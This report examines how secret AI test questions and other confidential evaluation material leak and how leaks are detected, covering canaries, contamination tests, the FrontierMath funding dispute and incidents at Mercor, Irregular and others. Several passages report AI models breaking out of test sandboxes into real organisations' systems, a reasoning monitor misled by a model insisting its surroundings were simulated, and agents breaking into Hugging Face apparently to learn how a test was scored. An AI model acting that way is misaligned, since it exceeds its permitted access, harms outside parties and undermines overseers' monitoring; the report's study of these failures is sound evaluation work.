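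The count is also too low because some leaked data is used only after counting ends. Some of Dragos's links were opened months after it sent them, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, and a prompt sent in November had little time to produce a result before the report appeared. In June 2024, as an experiment, the security company Permiso deliberately left an AWS key in a public file on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Attackers tried the key within minutes, but heavy use began only about 40 days later, when they ran more than 75,000 prompts in two days, according to SC Media's *'LLM hijacking' of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*. A test that ended after a month would have detected the leak but missed nearly all of the damage.

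Dragos therefore measured a minimum for the services it tested during those months. The result doesn't apply to an AI auditor that keeps documents on its own machines and lets a handful of people read them, but it applies more directly to one that sends its secret questions through a router or a cheap host, because those questions pass through the same chain of companies as Dragos's prompts.

### How likely is a canary to catch a leak?

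A canary can reveal a theft only if the thief copies it. Suppose an auditor has a large collection of secret questions and plants canaries in 5% of them. If a thief copies 20 questions at random, the chance that none has a canary is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance of taking at least one is 64%. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor would have to plant canaries in about 14% of the questions. A thief who copies the whole collection will take a canary even if there is only one.

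The thief must then use the canary somewhere the auditor is watching. If there is only a 10% chance that a thief ever tries the planted links and keys, the chance of catching the theft of 20 questions falls from 64% to 6.4%. The true chance that a thief tries them depends heavily on what the thief wants. Dragos baited its prompts with cloud keys, which ordinary criminals can turn into money. Somebody who steals exam questions to improve a model's score doesn't need to log in to an AWS account and may never open a link. Marker strings, which testers place in AI test sets and later look for in a model's output, are designed to detect that kind of theft.

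A thief can also remove canaries, and so can software meant to protect data. Dragos recommends filtering passwords and keys out of prompts before sending them. If the filter removed an auditor's planted keys, the secret questions would still be sent, but without the keys that could reveal a leak. The auditor could exempt its canaries from the filter or use plain web links, which are less likely to be removed, but a visit to a link is weaker evidence of a breach.

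Canaries have a large advantage over the other methods because the owner of the secret can watch for leaks itself. A developer that shares documents with three auditors can put a different canary in each copy. If a canary is used, the developer learns that there was a leak and which copy it came from, even if the auditor didn't notice the breach or didn't want to admit it. The estimate then doesn't depend on the probability that an auditor reports a breach.

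A lack of canary alarms is also evidence of a low leak rate, but it is weak evidence if the canaries are unlikely to detect a leak. If they would catch 32% of leaks, no alarms in 100 audits would put the upper bound on the leak rate at about 9%. If they would catch 6.4%, the bound would be about 47%. An auditor that wants to cite a lack of alarms as evidence of good security should first stage some thefts and measure how often the canaries detect them.

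## How can anyone tell that secret AI test questions have leaked?

Canaries like those Dragos used would probably miss a thief who only wants to train a model on secret test questions. The best evidence is likely to be in the model itself, which would score higher on those questions without being more capable, and may also reproduce their wording or their mistakes.

Training on leaked questions can raise a model's score substantially. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, tested a small open model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, on part of MMLU-Pro, a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. It got 16.1% right, when random guessing would get about 10%. After one training pass through the same questions and answers, it got 47.5%. Anyone who saw only the second score would greatly overestimate the model's knowledge of physics and economics. Accidental contamination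 usually inflates scores less, because the questions are a tiny part of the training text.

### How questions reach a model

Cheng and colleagues think that most contamination is unintentional, because the web text developers collect includes copies of benchmarks. Developers try to remove these copies by searching for runs of words that match a test question, but reworded questions can often get past this filter, according to *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026). The same paper describes "search-time contamination", in which a model with web access finds the answers online during the test. The model itself may then show no sign of contamination, and the evidence is in its search log.

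A secret test set can also leak through the people who wrote it, the contractors who checked it, or an intruder. But ordinary testing exposes the questions even when everyone is careful, because the developer receives every question a tester sends to its model through an API. The tester usually doesn't send the official answers, since it can mark the replies on its own computers. A developer that wanted to train on the questions would have to get answers elsewhere, for example from paid experts or a stronger model.

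A developer can also benefit from secret questions without training on them. Suppose it builds ten versions of a model, tests each one on the questions and releases the version with the best score. That score will be somewhat inflated, but tests for memorised text will not detect this because the model was never trained on the questions.

### Looking for memorised text

Some testers put a marker string, such as 32 random letters and digits, in every file of a test set and ask developers to leave any document that contains it out of their training data. To check whether a developer did so, a tester can give the model the first part of the string and ask for the rest. If each character has 16 possible values, the chance of guessing even the next eight is about one in 4.3 billion, so a model that answers correctly almost certainly trained on a document containing the string.

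The document containing the string may not have been the test set, since people sometimes copy the string into discussions of the benchmark. If the model can't reproduce the string, that is only weak evidence that the test set stayed out of the training data, because the developer may have removed the string and kept the questions, or the model may have seen the string too few times to memorise it. The string also doesn't help detect leaks through an API if the tester sends only the questions.

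Testers can also give a model the start of a test question and check whether it produces the rest. This can falsely suggest a leak if only a few predictable words are missing, because a model that has never seen the question may guess them. It can also miss a real leak if half a page is missing, because even a model that trained on the question may fail to reproduce that much. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) examines both kinds of error.

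A third test uses the order of the questions. Many benchmarks could list their questions in any order, but the published file has only one. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) compares the probability a model gives to the file in its published order with the probabilities it gives to shuffled versions. If the model was not trained on the file, the chance that it gives the published order a higher probability than all of 999 random shuffles is one in 1,000. The test could detect contamination in models as small as 1.4 billion parameters, in sets of only 1,000 questions, and in files that appeared only a few times in the training data. It found little evidence of widespread contamination in four public models.

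*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to several small open models, using benchmarks in many languages, and flagged every model except one. Real differences between the benchmarks may explain the contrast, but some of the flags could be false alarms, because the test assumes that no order is more natural than another. XQUAD, one of the flagged benchmarks, has several questions about each paragraph. If the file keeps them together, each question helps to predict the next, and even a model that was not trained on the file may give the published order a higher probability.

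The order test needs the probabilities that a model assigns to text, which many commercial APIs don't provide. It is also poorly suited to secret questions that a tester sends one at a time, because the developer may never see them in a fixed order.

### When "no evidence" means little

A test that finds no contamination may be too weak to detect it. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, cite a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 contamination audits (60%) reached the right conclusion. They then work out how much contamination a test could detect, which is another form of the detection probability.

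Suppose the tester gives every question a score, such as how predictable the model finds its wording. Their measure of the test's quality, *e*, is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. With *m* questions and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the smallest share of leaked questions that the test has an 80% chance of detecting is about

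2.486 ÷ (*e* × √*m*)

If *e* is 0.5, a test on 400 questions can detect a leak of about 25% of them, but with 50 questions, about 70% must have leaked. If *e* is 0.3, a test on 50 questions wouldn't have an 80% chance of detecting the leak even if every question had leaked.

These figures are rough. In the paper's experiments, the formula gave unreliable sample sizes when it called for small samples, and it failed in all nine set-ups that had passed the validity checks. To estimate *e*, testers also need questions that the model has certainly seen and similar ones that it certainly hasn't, and outsiders rarely have both for a commercial model. Training on the exact text also left a stronger trace in the experiments than training on a paraphrase, so a developer that rewords the questions first is harder to catch.

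### Planting answers and wording

Testers can make a leak easier to detect by preparing the test set in advance. DyePack does this with deliberately wrong answers. The tester adds one of several distinctive phrases, such as "Trust your intuition-select one!", to some of the questions. For each phrase, the tester picks one option at random and marks it as the correct answer to every question containing that phrase. In the experiments, altered questions made up a tenth of the test set.

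A model that trained on the file learns to choose the planted option when it sees the phrase. The tester drew each planted option at random from ten, so a clean model has a one in ten chance of favouring the right one for each phrase. The chance that it does so for all eight phrases is one in 100 million, and the chance for at least seven is about seven in ten million. With only one phrase, the tester would wrongly accuse one clean model in ten.

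Cheng and colleagues tested this method on five open models. Before training on the MMLU-Pro file, no model gave the planted answer for more than one of the eight phrases. After training, every model did so for at least seven. The method also worked, though less reliably, on questions with free-text answers, where the planted answer was a particular opening sentence. One model picked up only four of six patterns, which still gave a false-alarm rate of 0.127%.

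DyePack needs only the model's ordinary answers, so outsiders can use it on a commercial model. But it can detect a leak only if the planted answers leak too, so it would work better for a stolen answer file than for API traffic, where the developer sees the questions but not the answers. A thief who checks the answers may also notice that many questions with odd phrases have wrong answers, and delete those questions. The DyePack paper acknowledges that the method can't guarantee to catch every contaminated model and can't protect a benchmark that is already public.

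*STAMP Your Content* (2025) puts the pattern in the wording instead. The owner rewords each item in several ways, adds a watermark (a slight statistical bias in the choice of words) to each version, then releases one version and keeps the rest private. If a model consistently gives the released wordings higher probabilities than the private ones, it has probably trained on them. This comparison again requires access to the model's probabilities. The owner also has to add the watermark before release, and rewording can introduce errors, which is a serious drawback for mathematics problems, where one wrong word can change the answer.

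*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) proposes another watermark that outsiders can detect. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) addresses how to correct an inflated score. Spiking the training data requires the developer's help, so it is of little use against a developer that wants to hide that it trained on test questions.

### Comparing old questions with new ones

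A tester can also look for an inflated score directly by comparing a model's results on exposed questions with its results on questions it can't have seen. These can be questions the tester held back from the start or newly written ones.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared models' accuracy on a popular public set of school arithmetic problems, GSM8k, with their accuracy on GSM1k, a new set written to match it. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8k problems also tended to have larger drops, which makes contamination (test problems appearing in training data) a more convincing explanation than a difference in difficulty. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the worst affected models could solve many of the new problems,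 so contamination wasn't the only reason they did well on GSM8k.

Developers also use new questions. OpenAI was concerned that its GPT-6 Astra model might have already been exposed to the old software flaws in a security benchmark, so it built a new version of the benchmark using flaws from the previous three months. New questions lose their advantage quickly, because testing a hosted model even once reveals them to its developer.

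| Method | Access needed | Can it detect training on questions taken from API traffic? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for matching words | The training data | Yes, unless the developer reworded them |
| Marker string | Ordinary answers | Only if the tester sent the string too |
| Order of questions | The model's probabilities | Probably not, since the questions may have had no fixed order |
| Planted wrong answers | Ordinary answers | No, if the tester kept the answers |
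| Planted wording | The model's probabilities | Yes, if the developer trained on the wording it received |
| Comparison of scores | Ordinary answers | Yes, if the tester has similar questions it never sent |

### How large must a gap be?

Suppose a model scores 60% on 250 exposed questions and 50% on 50 held-out ones. The gap of 10 points looks suspicious, but a model's score on a limited number of questions depends partly on luck. The standard error, a measure of how far the gap would typically vary by chance, is

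√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 250 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) = 0.077, or 7.7 points

The 95% interval for the true gap extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly −5 to +25 points. It includes zero, so chance remains a reasonable explanation. The observed gap would have to be about 15 points to rule out chance by the usual standard.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the held-out set. Even with unlimited exposed questions, the standard error would be 7.1 points. If the tester split the same 300 questions evenly, the standard error would fall to 5.7 points and a gap of about 11 points would be enough, but the tester would have to withhold half of its questions from the developer.

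A leak that raises the score by 15 points would still go undetected about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the observed gap as to widen it. The true effect would have to be about 22 points for an 80% chance of detection. If the model can solve half of the questions without having seen them, it would need to have memorised the answers to about 108 of the 250 exposed questions to gain 22 points. The 10-point gap, if real, would correspond to 50 memorised answers.

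The calculation also assumes that both sets are equally hard. Randomly assigning questions to the two sets makes a large difference in difficulty less likely, but with only 50 held-out questions, some difference will often remain.

### FrontierMath

These difficulties all arise in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, announced it in November 2024. Contributors signed NDAs and, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, were told not to discuss the problems by email or put them in common online editing tools. Many didn't know that an AI developer was paying for the work and would receive it.

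The public learned of OpenAI's support on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had all the problems and their solutions except for 50 that Epoch was still finalising and would share without solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement.

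Tamay Besiroglu, an associate director at Epoch, wrote that the two organisations had "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material. In the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, commenters urged Epoch to get this in writing. One of the mathematicians doubted that a written agreement would help much, because it was unclear how anyone could check whether OpenAI had kept it. Others pointed out that a ban on training wouldn't stop OpenAI from using the problems to choose between versions of a model. An OpenAI employee has denied that the company used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all.

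OpenAI already had many of the problems and solutions when it announced o3, according to The Decoder, and the held-out set wasn't ready. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote in January 2025 that he personally believed the score was legitimate, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. A month after the announcement, the public still had no independent evidence that OpenAI had kept its promise, and a written contract wouldn't have provided any.

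A lower score in an independent test doesn't prove cheating. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that OpenAI reported o3-mini solving over 32% of FrontierMath problems, while the model solved only 11% in Epoch's own set-up. Differences in the tools and instructions a model receives can produce a gap like this, so a fair comparison of exposed and held-out problems has to use the same set-up for both.

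Epoch has since published several such comparisons. It sorts FrontierMath into Tiers 1–3 and a harder Tier 4. At the time of these tests, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with solutions. The results below come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

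| Model and tier | Problems whose solutions OpenAI had | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

The first row is close to the worked example, with a gap of 10 points and a standard error of 7.5. Epoch AI correctly says that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps is statistically significant. But one would also expect a gap of this size if the model had memorised about 40 of the 237 solutions, so the result can't rule that out.

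In Tier 4, the models did much better on the problems that OpenAI had never received from Epoch, whereas memorised solutions would have helped them on the problems OpenAI did have. An exact calculation, which suits so few problems better than the standard error, gives a probability of about 7% that chance alone would produce a gap as unusual as GPT-5.4 Pro's, and about 3% for GPT-5.2 Pro's. Epoch AI called the earlier result "no evidence of over-fitting". However, the held-out Tier 4 problems may be easier, which could hide a moderate amount of memorisation. The two results also support each other less than they seem to, because different models tend to solve the same problems.

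Testing a model from a developer that never had the solutions would help show whether a score gap comes from contamination or from a difference in difficulty. If OpenAI's model scored 10 points higher on the exposed problems of Tiers 1–3 than on the held-out ones, and a rival's model did too, the exposed problems would probably be easier. If the rival's model showed no gap, contamination would be more plausible, though the small number of held-out problems would still limit the evidence.

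The held-out problems also weren't fully hidden from OpenAI. It had the text of the 53 in Tiers 1–3, but not the solutions. Epoch didn't give OpenAI the 20 in Tier 4, but it submitted them to GPT-5.2 Pro through the ChatGPT website, so their text passed through OpenAI's computers.

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says that the benchmark now has 338 problems and that OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of them. The corrections might allow another test of the old models. Where the old official answer was wrong, a model was unlikely to give that exact answer unless it had trained on it. If OpenAI's models gave these wrong answers more often on problems whose solutions OpenAI held than on the others, Epoch would have evidence much like DyePack's, without having planted anything.

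Comparing scores is becoming less useful on Tier 4 because the best models solve nearly every problem. OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra, which leaves no room for a meaningful gap. But Astra could only score that high by also solving nearly all of the held-out problems, and memorisation can't explain that if their solutions stayed secret.

Epoch uses different terms for a newer benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, which has funding from Schmidt Sciences. Mathematicians have tried and failed to solve its problems, so there were no solutions to leak when it was released. Epoch sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions, and has committed to offering that access on equal terms, with no exclusive deals. Once somebody solves a problem, the solution is published and Epoch removes the problem from the benchmark.

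### A different copy for each recipient

When several people or companies receive the same questions, the tester may also want to know which of them leaked. The tester can word each question in two equivalent ways, such as "Find the smallest prime" and "What is the smallest prime", and randomly choose which version of each question to send to each recipient. With 20 questions, there are 2^20, or about a million, combinations. If a leaked copy turns up, the chance that a particular innocent recipient's copy matches it exactly is therefore about one in a million. With 100 recipients, the chance that any innocent recipient's copy matches is about one in 10,000.

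The evidence is weaker if only part of the test leaks. If five questions leak, an innocent recipient has a one in 32 chance of matching them by luck. Small changes by the leaker weaken the evidence less. If the tester accepts any copy that matches on at least 18 of the 20 questions, the chance of a false match is about one in 5,000.

Two recipients can defeat this system by comparing their copies, which will differ in the wording of about ten of the 20 questions. If they choose between the two wordings at random for those ten, the mixed copy will match each of them on about 15 of the 20 questions. An innocent recipient has a 2% chance of matching on at least 15, so among 100 recipients, about two innocent ones would look as guilty as the leakers. Cryptographers have designed codes that can still identify a member of a small group of leakers, but these codes need far more than 20 marked questions,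 and the number grows roughly with the square of the group's size.

A single leaker can remove the marks even more easily by asking a language model to reword every question. The tester can make this harder by putting the marks in the content, for example by giving each recipient different numbers in a mathematics problem. A leaker who changed the numbers would have to solve the problem again to get the answer. But different numbers can make a problem easier or harder, so two developers' scores would no longer be strictly comparable.

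Marked copies, in which each recipient's questions are worded differently, are harder to use when the leaked questions turn up only inside a model. The tester has no leaked text to compare, so they must check which wording of each question the model assigns a higher probability, as in STAMP. If the wording sent to one recipient scores higher in 15 of 20 questions, a result at least that strong would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Even a perfect match identifies only the copy, which an intruder may have stolen from a recipient who kept their promise of secrecy.

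## What is the record of outside parties in AI development and testing?

AI developers share confidential material with a few specialist auditors and with a larger number of academics, suppliers of training data, software vendors and companies that get early access to a model. Most publicly known leaks happened in this larger group. Some of these parties gave the material to far more people than an auditor would, or held data that ordinary criminals could sell, so their leaks are weak evidence of how reliably a small testing organisation would keep secrets.

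### Researchers with a copy of the weights

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, somebody posted a copy on 4chan, an anonymous online forum. The weights then spread through file-sharing networks, and Meta could not get them back.

Meta found out quickly because the leaker published the files. If a researcher had quietly given them to one company, Meta might never have known.

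The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. Suppose each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking the file. With 1,000 recipients, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.995^1000, or 99.3%. With three recipients, it is 1.5%. A developer that shares a secret with three auditors therefore has a much smaller risk than Meta had, even if the auditors' staff are no more trustworthy than the academics. LLaMA's weights were also useful to thousands of hobbyists, while few people could do much with a file of secret test questions.

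### Suppliers that held customers' data

Mixpanel analyses how people use its clients' websites, and OpenAI was a client. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI API Users Hit With Third-Party Security Breach* reports that Mixpanel became aware on 9 November 2025 that an attacker had exported a set of customer data. OpenAI received the affected dataset on 25 November, 16 days later, and told the public the next day.

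The data included names, email addresses and rough locations of people with OpenAI API accounts, but no prompts, passwords or API keys. OpenAI at first described the people affected as API users. In December it added a clarification to its *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), saying that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, such as those who had sent requests to its help centre. OpenAI said it had notified everyone affected at the same time, so these ChatGPT users would have known they were included before the public did.

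None of this was an AI secret, but the case does show a delay, since OpenAI had to wait for its vendor before it could see what had been lost. A developer whose documents leak from an auditor would also depend on the auditor to learn what was lost.

The 2026 breach at Mercor came much closer to developers' secrets. Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A hacking group planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The code collected passwords and keys from systems that installed the library, including Mercor's.

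The extortion gang Lapsus$ later claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to contain internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects.

Mercor (2026) gave a much less alarming account in an update on 25 June, saying that the breach had affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. It said the effect on customer information was also "very limited", because many customers work on their own platforms, and that it had given each customer the findings that concerned it. In the update, Mercor didn't name any customers or describe what the intruder took from them. Personal data clearly left Mercor, but the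 public can't tell which developers lost secrets or how important those secrets were.

Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), which Massachusetts has published, gives more precise dates. It tells experts that the intruder had access from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. In early April, Mercor had emailed the experts about an incident, but it sent the formal letter 87 days after the access ended. Mercor had to write the letter because of the personal data, and might not have written one otherwise, since notification laws rarely cover a developer's training plans.

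By late April, at least seven groups of plaintiffs had brought class actions against Mercor, and Meta had paused its work with the company, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Mercor disputes the claims in the lawsuits. In June it wrote that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, but teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta had ended the relationship after a security review. The two accounts conflict unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

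Unlike Mercor, an auditor doesn't hold records on millions of people, so it is a less obvious target for extortion. But software for testing models also has to connect to AI services, which is what LiteLLM does, and Mercor said the attack hit thousands of companies. An auditor that had installed the infected version could have lost its keys just as easily. It could also lose test questions through a hosting company, as Dragos lost its planted prompts.

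### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at hacking. The company gave about 50 organisations access so they could improve their defences. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private Discord chat had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

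Bloomberg reported that one member of the group worked for a contractor of Anthropic, and that the group guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's naming habits. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are much stronger evidence than an anonymous boast. The group said it acted out of curiosity, and Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks, though outsiders had little means of checking this.

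Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own core systems. In that statement, Anthropic did not confirm who had got in, how they had done so, or how long they had used the model, and it did not make clear whether it had noticed anything before Bloomberg called.

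If Bloomberg's sources were right, the group's guess relied partly on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). The intruder lost access to Mercor on 30 March, eight days before the group reached the model. Mercor's staff may not have thought of the format of a web address as a valuable secret. A leak that one supplier honestly describes as minor can still help someone get past another supplier's security.

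David Lindner, the head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. His reasoning fits the LLaMA example. He also told Fortune that if a random online forum could reach the model, China must already have breached it, but this was a guess about undetected breaches, and he offered no direct evidence.

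Like auditors, the vendor had logins for models that the public can't use, so its position was closer to an auditor's than Mercor's was. An intruder stole a key from METR, and the theft would have caused a similar breach if the key had given access to an unreleased model.

Developers can also expose such secrets themselves. Fortune learned of Mythos before the announcement because a security lapse had left details of the model in a publicly accessible database.

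### Irregular's test environment

Irregular is a company that tests how well AI models can hack. In some of its tests, models that should have been isolated could reach the internet, and they broke into the systems of real organisations. This was not a leak of evaluation material, and Irregular says it has no evidence that anyone breached a customer's systems or that a customer's data leaked. The case is still relevant to secrecy because it shows how long a serious fault at a professional evaluator can go unnoticed.

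On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a test environment, which prompted Anthropic to check its records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models might have had internet access. The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, covering six runs, all in Irregular's environment.

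The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so about three months had passed. Anthropic told Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Irregular had not noticed either. Both companies held records that could have revealed the fault, but a legal commentary on Mondaq points out that nobody reviewed them until an unrelated event prompted them to.

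The review, though careful, missed a set of runs that also had internet access, because the AI agent Anthropic used to search for the relevant records overlooked them. Staff found these runs in August while assembling transcripts (full records of what a model wrote and did) for METR, which was going to investigate. One contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, that had gone undetected for about seven months. Anthropic now counts seven affected runs, all in tests built by the same partner.

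Preparing material for an outside investigator helped Anthropic find a failure that its own search had missed. METR's investigation also means it holds more secrets, since its agreement with Anthropic gives it wide access to transcripts and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR.

### How good is the search now?

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

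Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but four cases are too few to estimate well how many the search would miss. A search with a 47% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 5% of the time. The test was also easy, because Anthropic already knew about these incidents when it designed the search. Incidents that look quite different may be harder to find.

Anthropic also checked whether its newer monitoring tools would have caught the three original incidents. Its live monitors, which can block a model's actions, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another type of monitor reads the model's reasoning after a run to look for recklessness or sabotage. It missed one incident because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. A human insider with a plausible story could mislead a reviewer in much the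 same way.

In July the company wrote that the incidents were closer to operational failures and that the models had thought the real systems were part of the exercise. After more analysis it withdrew the second claim as too strong, and said the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real. An outside holder's first account of a breach deserves similar caution. The British budget inquiry also had to revise its figures once investigators had fuller logs.

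In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular says that detection was hard because these tests ask models to carry out attacks, so the logs are full of behaviour that ordinary security software would flag. The incidents also tended to occur late in long runs, often after hundreds of steps. Justin Elze, of the security consultancy TrustedSec, said that a testing company should have solved this problem before selling its services.

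Elze has a point, at least about this fault. Both companies say they didn't mean the machines to be online. In an environment meant to have no internet access, any successful connection to an outside address is a warning sign, and software can look for one without having to judge whether an attack is part of the exercise. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies, which suggests that each may have assumed the other had checked.

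A leak of test questions would probably have been harder to notice. The affected runs each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work and left long transcripts, and outside victims might have complained. Copying a file of questions would leave far less evidence and have no outside victims.

### What Irregular told the public

The incidents were rare per run, occurring in six of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Irregular says that they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. The share of large clients affected was much higher. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached outside organisations during tests with Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes that Irregular's website also lists Google as a customer, so at least three of those four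 large customers had an incident. The count by client matters more to a developer choosing an evaluator, because one fault in a shared environment can affect thousands of runs and cause visible trouble in only a few.

Most of the details came from the customers. Willison (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address. Irregular published its own findings later and said it had waited until all the relevant customers had commented publicly. Waiting was considerate, but it shows how duties to customers can delay an evaluator's disclosures. An evaluator may even feel unable to disclose anything if a customer prefers silence.

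Irregular does not say in its account how many incidents occurred. It says the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario" and that the later disclosures were not materially separate incidents. Anthropic, however, says each of the three incidents it first reported involved a different fictional scenario. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that a shared root cause doesn't make several incidents into one. He also complained that an outside reader could not check anything in the post.

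Some of the criticism seems to go too far. The Record writes that Irregular did not say whether it had notified the third parties, but Irregular's post says that it made sure they were told. Irregular's statement that it has "no evidence" of a customer data leak may also be true, but it is weak evidence that nothing leaked, because the company had no evidence of the intrusions either until a customer went looking.

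The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was more open about a similar problem. Models had acted against real targets during one of its evaluations. According to The Record, the evaluation allowed them internet access. In its report, the institute named the models, gave the number and nature of the incidents and when staff detected them, and promised an independent review. A spokesperson said the institute's investigation had found no harm. As with Irregular, the incidents concerned what the models did, not whether the institute kept developers' secrets.

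Clients need a way to find out whether a fault affected their own tests. A commentary in SC Media recommends that evaluators keep a dated record of each run, including the environment's version and network settings. It also proposes that contracts require evaluators to notify every client whose tests used a faulty set-up, even if the fault was found in someone else's test. These measures would also help with leaks. If an intruder got into a shared document store, each developer would want to know whether its files were there, and an evaluator without such records might be unable to say.

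An AI system being tested can break into confidential material, as outsiders and employees can. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how their test was scored.

### The record of specialist evaluators

| Type of holder | What got out | How it came to light | Closeness to an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers approved for LLaMA | Model weights | The leaker posted them publicly after about a week | Low: many recipients, each with a full copy |
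| Mixpanel | Names, email addresses and locations of OpenAI users | The vendor found it; OpenAI had the data 16 days later | Low: no AI secrets |
| Mercor | Experts' personal data and some customer information | A wider attack on LiteLLM became known; Lapsus$ claimed the data | Moderate: served several rival developers |
| Vendor with access to Mythos Preview (reported) | Use of a restricted model | The users showed a journalist after two weeks | High: a login for a restricted model |
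| METR | Nothing sensitive, as far as METR knows | An outside researcher reported the faulty viewer; heavy use revealed the stolen key | It is one |
| Irregular | No evaluation material, as far as Irregular knows | A customer's review, three to seven months later | It is one |

The pattern in these cases partly reflects how they came to light. Someone published the stolen material, demonstrated the access or demanded money, or the data included legally protected personal details. In Irregular's case, a competitor's announcement prompted a customer to check. If a specialist evaluator quietly let one developer see another's secrets, there would be none of these signs. The FrontierMath dispute was unusual because contributors and observers could at least ask publicly what OpenAI had received.

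The most direct evidence about a specialist auditor comes from two incidents at METR, a stolen key and a faulty transcript viewer. Neither was discovered by a system that watched for copied files, so the incidents give little reason to think METR would have noticed a careful thief.

One known breach of confidential material in a year, through the viewer, is also weak evidence of how often such breaches happen. The usual 95% interval for a count of one is about 0.025 to 5.6, so the true average could be anywhere from one breach every 40 years to more than five a year, before allowing for any that METR missed.

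Even a record with no known leaks would leave a wide range of possible leak rates. The UK institute has assessed some 30 models. Suppose none of the assessments led to a known leak. If the institute would have noticed every leak, the bound of 3/*n* rules out only leak rates above about 10% per model. If it would have noticed only one in five, the bound rises to 50%. The assessments also share staff, offices and computers, so they are not 30 independent trials.

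The evidence is even weaker when counted in years instead of models. The institute was founded in November 2023, so it has operated for about three years. An organisation with a 63% chance of a leak each year would still go three years without one about 5% of the time. The same limits apply to Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

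## How can an auditor do the work while holding fewer secrets?
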